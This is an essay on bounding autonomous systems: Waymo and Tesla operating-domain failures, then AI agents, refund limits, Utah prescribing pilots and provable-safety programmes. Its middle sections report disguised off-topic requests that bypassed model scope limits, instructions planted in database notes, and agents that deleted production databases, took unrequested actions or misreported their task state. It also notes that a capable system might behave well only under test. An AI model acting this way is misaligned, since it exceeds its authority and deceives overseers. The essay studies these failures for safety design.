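On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) places the collision within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

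The braking proof by Selvaraj and colleagues assumes that obstacles first appear at least a braking distance away. A child stepping out from behind a parked SUV can easily be closer than that. A car doing 30 km/h needs 6.9 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². If a child appears 4 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 20 km/h even with an instant response. If the car were initially doing 20 km/h, it would stop in 3.1 metres, before reaching the child.

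A low speed cap near schools, or the kind of restriction Austin had requested, which excludes school buses and children on their way to class, would therefore have made the assumption true more often. Both measures need only a map and a timetable, but neither would protect a child who runs into the street away from a school and outside school hours.

### A limit that existed only on paper

In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that a human has to supervise, was switched on. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering function was for highways without cross traffic, but the software let the driver use Autopilot on this highway, which had cross traffic.

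The National Transportation Safety Board's list of causes included the driver's inattention and Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The board had already asked carmakers for such restrictions in 2017, after a similar crash.

Here the third premise failed, that the system stays in its domain. In cases like this one, it is the easiest of the three to repair, because a map can show which highways have junctions and the software can be built not to engage outside the system's domain. Waymo's cars already work this way. Their remaining failures are harder to prevent because they occur on roads that the map allows.

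### What crash rates can show

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Those figures come without a mileage or a margin of error.

In an earlier study, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even at its lower end, the robotaxis would have fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Some caution is warranted because the researchers work for Waymo, but companies have to report crashes to NHTSA and outsiders can check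 the counts.

This is good evidence that the cars were safer on average in the places where they drove, but much weaker evidence that the environment model is right. Waymo's cars passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes many times without hitting anyone, so those events don't count toward a crash rate, even though each one exposed a mistake in the software.

The average can also hide a rare danger, as in Wiesbrock's example. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 60 million miles, roughly what Waymo has driven in California since 2023, they would have 240 crashes, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have 43. Now suppose that one mile in every 100,000, or 600 miles in all, is in a closed construction lane, and that the robotaxis crash there at 100 times the average human rate. That would add 0.24 crashes, too few to detect in a total of 43.

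Results from one version of the software may not apply to the next. Evidence about hardware and general driving skill probably carries over, but Kusano's data end seven months before Waymo released the software that drove past school buses, so the statistics could not have revealed that fault.

A wider domain also complicates the comparison, because human drivers crash less often per mile on motorways than on city streets. Suppose their injury rates are four per million miles in the city and one on the motorway. A fleet that splits its miles equally between the two should be compared with a human rate of 2.5. If analysts kept using the city figure, a fleet that was as safe as human drivers would appear 38% safer. Separate figures for each type of road would avoid this, but each would rest on fewer crashes and have a wider confidence interval.

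### From city streets to freeways

Waymo had a strong commercial reason to open freeway rides to the public, which it did in November 2025. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about how long robotaxis took to cross the city, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A 30-kilometre trip takes 51 minutes at an average of 35 km/h, but 26 minutes if 24 of those kilometres are on a freeway at 90 km/h, so the same car can carry nearly twice as many passengers in a day.

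The service was also spreading geographically. In the same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area in which Waymo may operate. Until then, the company had been confined to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It was already providing more than a million rides a month in the two regions. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas and offered freeway rides in five of them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports. (Potter counts 15 areas.)

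For such changes, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* includes a form for amending the "operational parameters" of a permit. The department can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the company has tested its vehicles enough to show that they pose no "unreasonable risk". The regulations don't define that term, as Inside Global Tech points out, so the department has considerable discretion over how much evidence it demands.

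Freeway driving requires some of the same abilities as city driving, such as detecting other cars and keeping a safe gap. Waymo had plenty of evidence about those, but higher speeds change the task. A car that takes two seconds to recognise a row of cones covers 22 metres in that time at 40 km/h and 58 metres at 105 km/h. Stopping in a lane, which is often a sensible response on a city street, may cause a crash on a freeway.

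The first failures on record came five months after the launch. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The road authority had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have removed the closed sections from its map. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

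On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Better information about closures was evidently not enough to prevent this. Waymo found that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It took the cars off freeways again the next day.

Waymo took longer to repair its software than to restrict freeway driving. It began installing a new version on 16 June, four weeks after the restriction, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote assistants could also do more to help. The recall report describes these changes but gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the new software still missed a closed lane.

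*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another change on 6 November to keep its cars away from such lanes. Wilkins reports that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later, while Potter dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. If these are separate events, the latest change failed within a week, but if they are the same event and Potter's date is right, the cars entered before the change was made.

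On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. To resume them in California, it has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

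That demand is partly about police. On 6 November a Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Construction zones and police are common on freeways, so the company could hardly exclude them from the domain without excluding freeways too.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November that together cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this problem and is still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). The car had followed the officer's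 directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list included people directing traffic, so this situation was foreseeable. But a checklist entry for "manual traffic control" wouldn't reveal that an instruction to wait remains in force while the officer is out of sight. A model that connects the instruction to a visible officer loses it as soon as a passing van blocks the view.

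NHTSA wants to define the "behavioral competencies" that automated vehicles need and to develop tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Narrowing again after a failure

Waymo has narrowed its domain as well as expanded it. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, which was empty, detected water that might be too deep on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood.

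An explicit domain is probably most useful in practice because an operator can restrict it before finding the cause of a failure. Waymo could prevent most repeats without first knowing why the software had driven into the water. It applied the restriction to all 3,791 affected vehicles in a day, which gave it time to develop a permanent remedy. The restriction is only as reliable as the forecasts and maps behind it, though, and they can miss a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

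In the floods, the school bus incidents and some of the closed-lane incidents, the car detected at least part of the problem, but its software responded incorrectly. Engineers usually plan for the edge of a domain by asking whether the sensors can detect a change in conditions. These cars needed a correct rule for responding to the change. In the school bus incidents, a rule about not blocking the bus took priority, and in the closed-lane incidents, a rule about avoiding other freeway hazards did.

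### What widening does to the old evidence

A guarantee for city streets still holds after a developer adds freeways to the domain, as long as the vehicle stays the same. In practice, the vehicle usually changes, because the developer has to modify its software to handle freeways.

In the June recall, Waymo installed the software for freeway construction zones on every vehicle capable of driverless operation, including cars on city streets. A rule that slows a car whenever it may be in a construction zone could, for instance, make it hesitate beside ordinary city roadworks. There is no sign that this update caused such trouble, but the school-bus fault arose in this way, when a general change to the predictions interacted with an older feature that had worked until then.

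A developer can limit the problem by keeping the software for each part of the domain separate or by repeating the old tests after each update. Repeating tests in simulation is cheap but covers only situations already in the simulator.

Snow is a further difficulty because it can start in the middle of a trip. In Denver, Waymo will have to either handle snow or suspend service on many winter days. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* points out that a following distance that is safe in clear weather may suddenly be too short when the weather changes. The car then has to determine whether it can still brake in time to avoid hitting the car in front, and how long it will take to restore a safe gap. If it can't brake in time, or restoring the gap would take too long, it should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

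Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h and the one behind takes half a second to respond. On a dry road, with the follower braking at 5 m/s² and the leader at up to 8, the follower needs a gap of about 30 metres. On snow, with the follower braking at 2 m/s² and the leader at up to 3, it needs about 52. A car keeping the dry-road gap is therefore about 22 metres too close as soon as it reaches snow.

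Slowing down restores a safe gap sooner than dropping back to 52 metres would, because the required gap shrinks with the follower's speed. If the leader keeps its speed and the follower brakes at 2 m/s², the gap is safe again after about one second, when the follower has slowed to 73 km/h. During that second, neither the guarantee for dry roads nor the one for snow covers the car. A developer who has proved each guarantee separately still has to handle the change from one to the other, which will happen many times every winter in a domain that includes both kinds of weather.

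## Can a general-purpose AI system be given a bounded domain?

A company can deploy a general-purpose language model for one job, such as handling refunds for a shoe shop. The deployment can have a boundary even though the model is still general. How much that boundary helps a safety argument depends on what it limits.

### What takes the place of roads and weather

*Sapien* (2026), which proposes software for enforcing policies on AI agents, describes an agent as a language model with tools. Some tools fetch information (e.g. reading an email), and others change something (e.g. making a bank transfer). A control program gives the model the task and the history so far, the model outputs the next tool call, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete. Most parts of this loop have a rough counterpart in driving.

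| Driving | Agent | Can ordinary software check the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | task | rarely, because something has to interpret the request |
| Other road users | users, and anyone whose text the agent reads | it can check who they are, but not what they want |
| Map | data sources | yes |
| Speed limiter | tools and permissions | yes |
| Hours of service | number of steps, running time | yes |
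| Weather | content of incoming text | no |

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four ways an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing a legitimate task. It can read more data than the task needs, use a tool for another purpose, affect people or systems beyond its target, or keep acting after a one-off job is done. For instance, an agent that books a flight and then schedules a daily search for cheaper ones has left its domain by continuing after the task ended, though each step seems helpful.

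### Limits on conditions and limits on actions

Designers can limit the conditions a system operates in or the actions it can take. For example, restricting an agent to refund requests limits its conditions, and preventing it from paying out more than €50 limits its actions. An ODD consists mostly of limits on conditions, but it can also limit actions, as a speed cap does.

A limit on the conditions a system operates in helps only while it holds, so something has to detect when it stops holding. For text, a learned model usually has to classify each message, and it has the same weaknesses as the learned monitors in vehicles. A limit on actions avoids this problem because enforcing it doesn't require a model of every message. If the payment software rejects every refund above €50, it does so whether the customer is honest, confused or trying to manipulate the agent.

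Designers still need a model of what each action can do. A €50 refund almost always costs €50, but deleting a record might do no harm or ruin a business. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and its backup in 2026. Permission to delete files therefore puts no useful limit on the harm. Limits on actions work best when the harm from each action varies little and adds up in a simple way.

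Broad categories of permission are also too coarse for a personal assistant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other seven were excessive, such as phoning an airport without being asked, or reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. Spending, sending and deleting each included both required and excessive actions, so a rule that allowed or banned any of these categories outright would have been wrong for some actions. A ban on reading private data would not have blocked any required action that day.

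### A refund agent

Suppose the shoe shop's agent can look up an order in one database, request a refund or pass the customer to an employee. The payment software carries out a refund of r euros only if:

- the customer paid for the order and has not already had a refund for it;
- r is no more than €50 and no more than the price paid;
- S + r is no more than €2,000, where S is the total refunded so far that day.

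It is easy to prove that the agent never refunds more than €2,000 in a day. The day's total, S, starts at zero, and the software adds a refund r only if the new total stays within the limit, so S is still within the limit after each refund. This property is an invariant, as in the braking proof by Selvaraj and colleagues. The language model is the nominal controller, and the proof needs no assumption about how it works or what customers write.

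The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to pay out money, and that the software handles one request at a time. Suppose S is €1,960 and two copies of the agent each request a €40 refund at the same moment. If the software checks both requests before updating S, both pass, and the total reaches €2,040.

Part of the agent's environment is now finite. If the database holds 200,000 orders and refunds are in whole cents, the agent can request about a billion different refunds. The three conditions determine the outcome of every request, so nobody has to test each one.

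The customer can still type anything. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the sensible ones either. Text can also enter through the database. A customer might type an instruction to the agent in the delivery notes, and the model might follow it. The shop could prevent this by letting the agent read only numbers, dates and fixed codes from the database. It could also replace the chat with a form and drop-down menus, but the shop would then have little need for a language model.

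The agent's replies are also open-ended. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about claiming a reduced fare. The payment software can't stop the shoe shop's agent from promising someone €5,000. Restricting the agent to approved sentences would prevent this, but it would make the agent's answers less helpful.

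The proof also doesn't show that the agent does its job well. It might pay €50 to each of 40 fraudsters every morning and leave nothing for honest customers. That could cost the shop €730,000 a year without breaking the daily limit. The agent might also refuse every request. The shop can decide how much it is willing to lose in a day, but it needs tests to find out whether the right people get refunds.

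### Intended purpose in law

The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems by their *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not refunding shoes. As with an ODD, the provider declares a scope and has to show that the system is acceptable within it. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, even if it falls outside the declared purpose.

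This approach doesn't suit a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to declare. The Act instead defines such models by their generality and gives their providers separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how it is used. Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk.

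The company that builds on the model supplies the purpose. If the shoe shop adapted its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, but its proposal still used intended purpose to decide which systems they cover.

Medical device law also relies on intended use, which it can define almost as precisely as an ODD defines operating conditions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation fixed the software's output and limited its use to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and to images from one model of camera.

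However, intended use depends largely on what the maker claims. A general chatbot can discuss the same eye disease with anyone, even if its maker says it isn't for medical use. A disclaimer doesn't stop the chatbot from answering, just as the owner's manual didn't stop Tesla's Autopilot from operating on a highway with cross traffic.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a deployment with a much firmer boundary. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients with mild to moderate acne give basic health information and upload photographs of their faces in different lighting. The AI analyses the images and recommends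 a treatment. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve or who need a non-topical drug go to a human clinician.

The diagnosis limits the operating conditions, and the list of treatments limits the AI's actions. The photographs are as unrestricted as the messages to the refund agent, so the AI may sometimes mistake another skin condition for acne. The list makes such a mistake less dangerous, because a cream is less likely to do serious harm than a drug like isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

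Limiting the system's actions doesn't remove every condition it has to check, though. Tazarotene, a topical acne drug, is also unsuitable during pregnancy, so if it is on the list, the system still has to find out whether the patient is pregnant. The list also doesn't prevent harm from delay, when a patient who has something other than acne tries a cream for weeks before seeing a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months, and only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties, which makes the domain's boundary hard to change. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, which gives it a reason to keep the domain within what the system can handle.

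Oversight loosens in stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. They then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, for about 500 more patients according to KSL, or until the 500th patient according to Bruce. After that, they check a weekly sample. Finding no serious errors in the first 100 patients would rule out only an error rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could support a much lower bound if those cases resembled the patients who enrol.

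A domain can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. The Utah Department of Commerce describes two other pilots in the state. One company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, while another, Legion, covers only maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions. Neither may renew controlled substances. Doctronic's list is much longer than Nolla's, but a doctor has already chosen the drug for each patient, whereas Nolla's AI makes that choice itself.

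Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns about scope creep. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that he hoped to include patients as young as 13 and saw promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Doctors usually treat both with oral drugs, so adding them would mean lifting the restriction to topical treatments, which is currently the main limit on harm.

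### Contracts for language-model agents

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, proposed a way to enforce limits on conditions and actions together. Their example is a care-home robot controlled by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check whether the residents are well and hydrated, bring water if necessary, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The model's plan passes through three layers:

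1. The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that the caregiver isn't authorised to request, that leaves out the water, or that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
2. The *operational layer* checks whether the current situation lies inside a certified ODD. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
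3. The *functional layer* controls the robot as it moves, for example by stopping it when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, as the radar's guarantee did for the brake controller.

The certified domain has five dimensions. Three of these resemble an ordinary ODD: physical layout, sensing conditions, and context, such as the time of day. Bensalem and colleagues add governance, meaning who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. A robot may be physically able to cross a crowded ward that it isn't allowed to enter. Within the domain, the operational layer sets an *autonomy envelope*, which specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. The envelope shrinks if conditions get worse, much as a car's domain is restricted when the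 car loses a sensor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers because the necessary information arrives at three different times. The robot has the request before it looks around, but it learns the state of the corridor only when it looks and its trajectory only as it moves. The argument is convincing for a robot, but the refund agent has no trajectory, and its payment software could check the state of the order and the size of the refund in a single step.

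The paper reports no experiments and illustrates the calculation with assumed success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. The failure probabilities add up to 0.23 (the bound p₁ + p₂ + p₃), so all three guarantees hold at least 77% of the time. If the second and third layers do better on plans that earlier layers have approved, at 0.94 and 0.96, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86, so roughly one plan in seven still fails at some layer.

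The illustration's assumed figures are also inconsistent, because a second exact formula from Bensalem and colleagues gives a different result, 0.826, for the same example. Another of their formulas is supposed to give a lower bound but yields 0.830, which is above 0.826. That formula adds back the cases where two layers fail together but doesn't correct for those where all three do. The simple bound of 77% is unaffected.

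Real probabilities would be hard to obtain. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply. Developers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they replaced the language model.

### Do models notice requests outside their scope?

Bensalem and colleagues assume a purpose-built domain checker because language models alone don't reliably recognise which requests fall within their domain. Their evidence comes from *OffTopicEval*, in which Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed models to act as one of 21 specialised assistants, such as an HR helper or a medical scheduler. The standing instructions listed what each assistant should answer and refuse.

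Lei and colleagues then asked the assistants 3,351 factual exam questions that none of them should answer. They also had another language model disguise each question as a request within the assistant's scope. For example, a medical scheduler might receive a mathematics problem phrased as a question about appointments. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
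|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues report that open-weight models missed an average of 12% of plain off-topic questions and 71% of disguised ones. But the 12 open-weight models in their main comparison missed about 30% of the plain questions and 74% of the disguised ones in English, so the 12% that Bensalem and colleagues cite is probably too low.

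Labs have since replaced all these models, the best of which already did well. Even so, a persistent user can exploit a small miss rate. If a model misses 5% of disguised questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting an answer. Lei and colleagues also got past GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 by disguising a request further.

Once a model has answered one off-topic question, it can become less likely to refuse others. After the Llama model, acting as an HR helper, had answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones.

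A reminder to follow the standing instructions, added after each question, raised the Llama model's refusal rate for disguised questions across all the assistants from 4% to 85%. But it also reduced the share of proper requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97% to 57%. As with the runway monitors, a stricter boundary can make a system much less useful.

An HR assistant that solves a mathematics problem does little harm, but Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a warning sign that the assistant may break more important rules too. Tests of agents with tools measure this danger more directly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted unrequested actions. Claude Code took such actions in 17.1% of runs when it had no explicit statement of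 what it was authorised to do, and in none when it had one.

The survey suggests that the agent was matching its actions to the written statement of scope rather than working out the limits from the task. A simpler explanation is that the statement gave the agent information it couldn't otherwise have had. Either way, writing the scope down helped a great deal, though users rarely list everything that is off limits.

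*ScopeBench* (2026) is a harder test, which checks whether an agent respects its scope when doing so means failing the task. The agent can produce the requested result only by breaking the stated limits, so every success is a violation. The success rate is only a minimum for the violation rate, because an agent may also break the limits and still not find the answer.

Filtering out malicious instructions would address only part of the problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases in which agents went beyond their instructions and sorts the pressures on agents into 14 types. Only two are malicious, and the other 12 are ordinary pressures that could arise in any delegated task.

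Software, rather than the agent, can enforce the scope, but somebody has to specify it for each task. This is easy for the refund agent, which does the same job all day. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that specifying scope per task isn't achievable in real systems where several agents share the same infrastructure, because companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour.

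When the researchers did enforce each agent's scope in their experiments, the software blocked the violations and, when the task was winnable, prevented most of the harm. Some harm remained because an agent could still misreport the state of its own task to disadvantage another agent. The agent was allowed to report on its task, and the software didn't check whether the report was true.

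## Could safety be proved for a general-purpose system in a bounded domain?

The shoe shop could prove a limit on its agent's refunds because the payment software adds up every euro, but there is no similar running total of a general-purpose system's effects on patients, customers or markets. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving safety relative to a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts.

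### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI order a medicine every Monday. In the world model, patients need at most 120 boxes a week and every order arrives in full within two weeks. The specification is that the hospital never runs out. After each order, the stock and outstanding orders together have to last until the following Monday's order arrives, which may take three weeks. Patients need at most 3 × 120 = 360 boxes in that time, so the hospital can't run out if it starts with 360 boxes and stock plus outstanding orders come to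 at least 360 after every order. The verifier only has to check that total each Monday and increase the order if the total is too low. The AI can be as complicated as the nominal controller in the braking proof.

This world model is an environment model, and its limits on demand and delivery times act as the assumption in a contract. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to an automated car, in which monitors check whether the world model's assumptions about the ODD still hold. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over.

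Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world. The cap on refunds comes close to level 5 for customer behavior, since it holds whatever customers type. One system can mix levels, for example with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

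The model may still be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the hospital to be 99% sure over ten years, or 520 orders, ε must be no more than about 1 in 52,000. For one year, 1 in 5,200 is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

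### What happened to the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, launched by Dalrymple, based on this approach. Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI's output through only after verifying it.

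The archived calls for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme list energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible applications, but the current programme page describes different priorities.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | mainly for controlling physical systems | also for software, hardware and groups of AI agents |
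| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit organisation | cancelled; money moved to the tools |
| Applications | energy, clinical trials, telecoms | second call for physical systems dropped; £22m for eight cybersecurity projects |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first cancellation. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would probably be developed without its funding. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

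The applications changed for a different reason. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than offering a general-purpose chat service. That plan depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

None of these reasons involves a failed attempt to model a power grid or a clinical trial, so the change of plan is weak evidence against modelling such domains. But ARIA will now test the idea there on a smaller scale than it intended. The cancelled machine-learning work included a strand on building world models that people could audit, according to a copy of the call published by fundsforNGOs. That strand would have directly addressed the second premise, that the assumptions hold throughout the domain.

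The early application projects are continuing to their scheduled end. There were nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, which works on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. This work is useful groundwork but does not yet provide a guarantee about a working supply chain.

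Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, both funded by ARIA, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability proofs through assume-guarantee reasoning, the method that linked the radar to the brake controller. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Why a proof might be worth the trouble

Testers see only how a system behaves during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a capable system could recognise a test and behave well only then, or that somebody could hide a trigger in it that testers would never find. A proof that covers every output doesn't depend on the system's motives, so the hospital's verifier applies the same checks to a malicious order as to a careless one.

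A proof is also much easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines of Python. They propose that an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and that computers run the program only if a checker accepts the proof. They would extend this to dangerous equipment. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, would not operate without a proof that its product was safe.

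Many narrow systems could provide much of the benefit of a general one. A general model could write one program that orders a hospital's medicines and another that schedules its operations, each with its own world model and proof. Only these narrow programs would then act on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of them won't be neural networks, because networks' inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Safety is also easier to specify for narrow programs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a service with one task often allows a definition of safety specific to that task, while a general assistant may need a broad definition of harm.

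Narrow programs can still interfere with one another. If the scheduling program adds 30 operations in one week, demand for an anaesthetic may exceed what the ordering program assumes. A contract can prevent this by requiring the scheduling program to guarantee a limit on the anaesthetic its operations need. But 50 programs form 1,225 pairs, and someone has to identify the pairs in which one program affects the other.

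Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controlling a superhuman AI. They say that because computers have a finite number of states, a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable AI may discover how. This is a good argument about a computer that the axioms describe completely, but no axioms describe a hospital completely, so a missing proof there may only mean that the description leaves out too much. For example, patients may well need fewer than 120 boxes next week even though nobody can prove it from first principles.

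### What the model leaves out

People are the hardest part of the hospital's environment to model. If a rumour of a shortage spreads, demand might rise to 200 boxes a week, and at that rate 360 boxes won't last three weeks. The AI might start the rumour itself by placing an unusually large order.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to understand. They propose allowing for a set of behaviours and proving safety for every one. The hospital could allow for 200 boxes a week and hold 600, but it would throw away more expired boxes.

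This works for a quantity with a plausible maximum, but not for a general assistant, because nobody knows how to bound what people might do after reading its advice. If the environment model allows readers to do anything, even a cake recipe can't be proved safe, since a reader might serve the cake to someone with a nut allergy. Assuming a narrower range of behaviour would make a proof possible, but then somebody has to show that real readers stay within that range.

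The specification can also omit a harm. An AI that orders 10,000 boxes will never let the hospital run out, but it may leave other hospitals with none. Designers can add a maximum order, and other AI systems can look for cases that a draft specification gets wrong, but each addition covers only a harm that a person or an AI has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. This objection is much stronger against a general assistant than against an ordering program, whose main harms a pharmacist could probably list in an afternoon.

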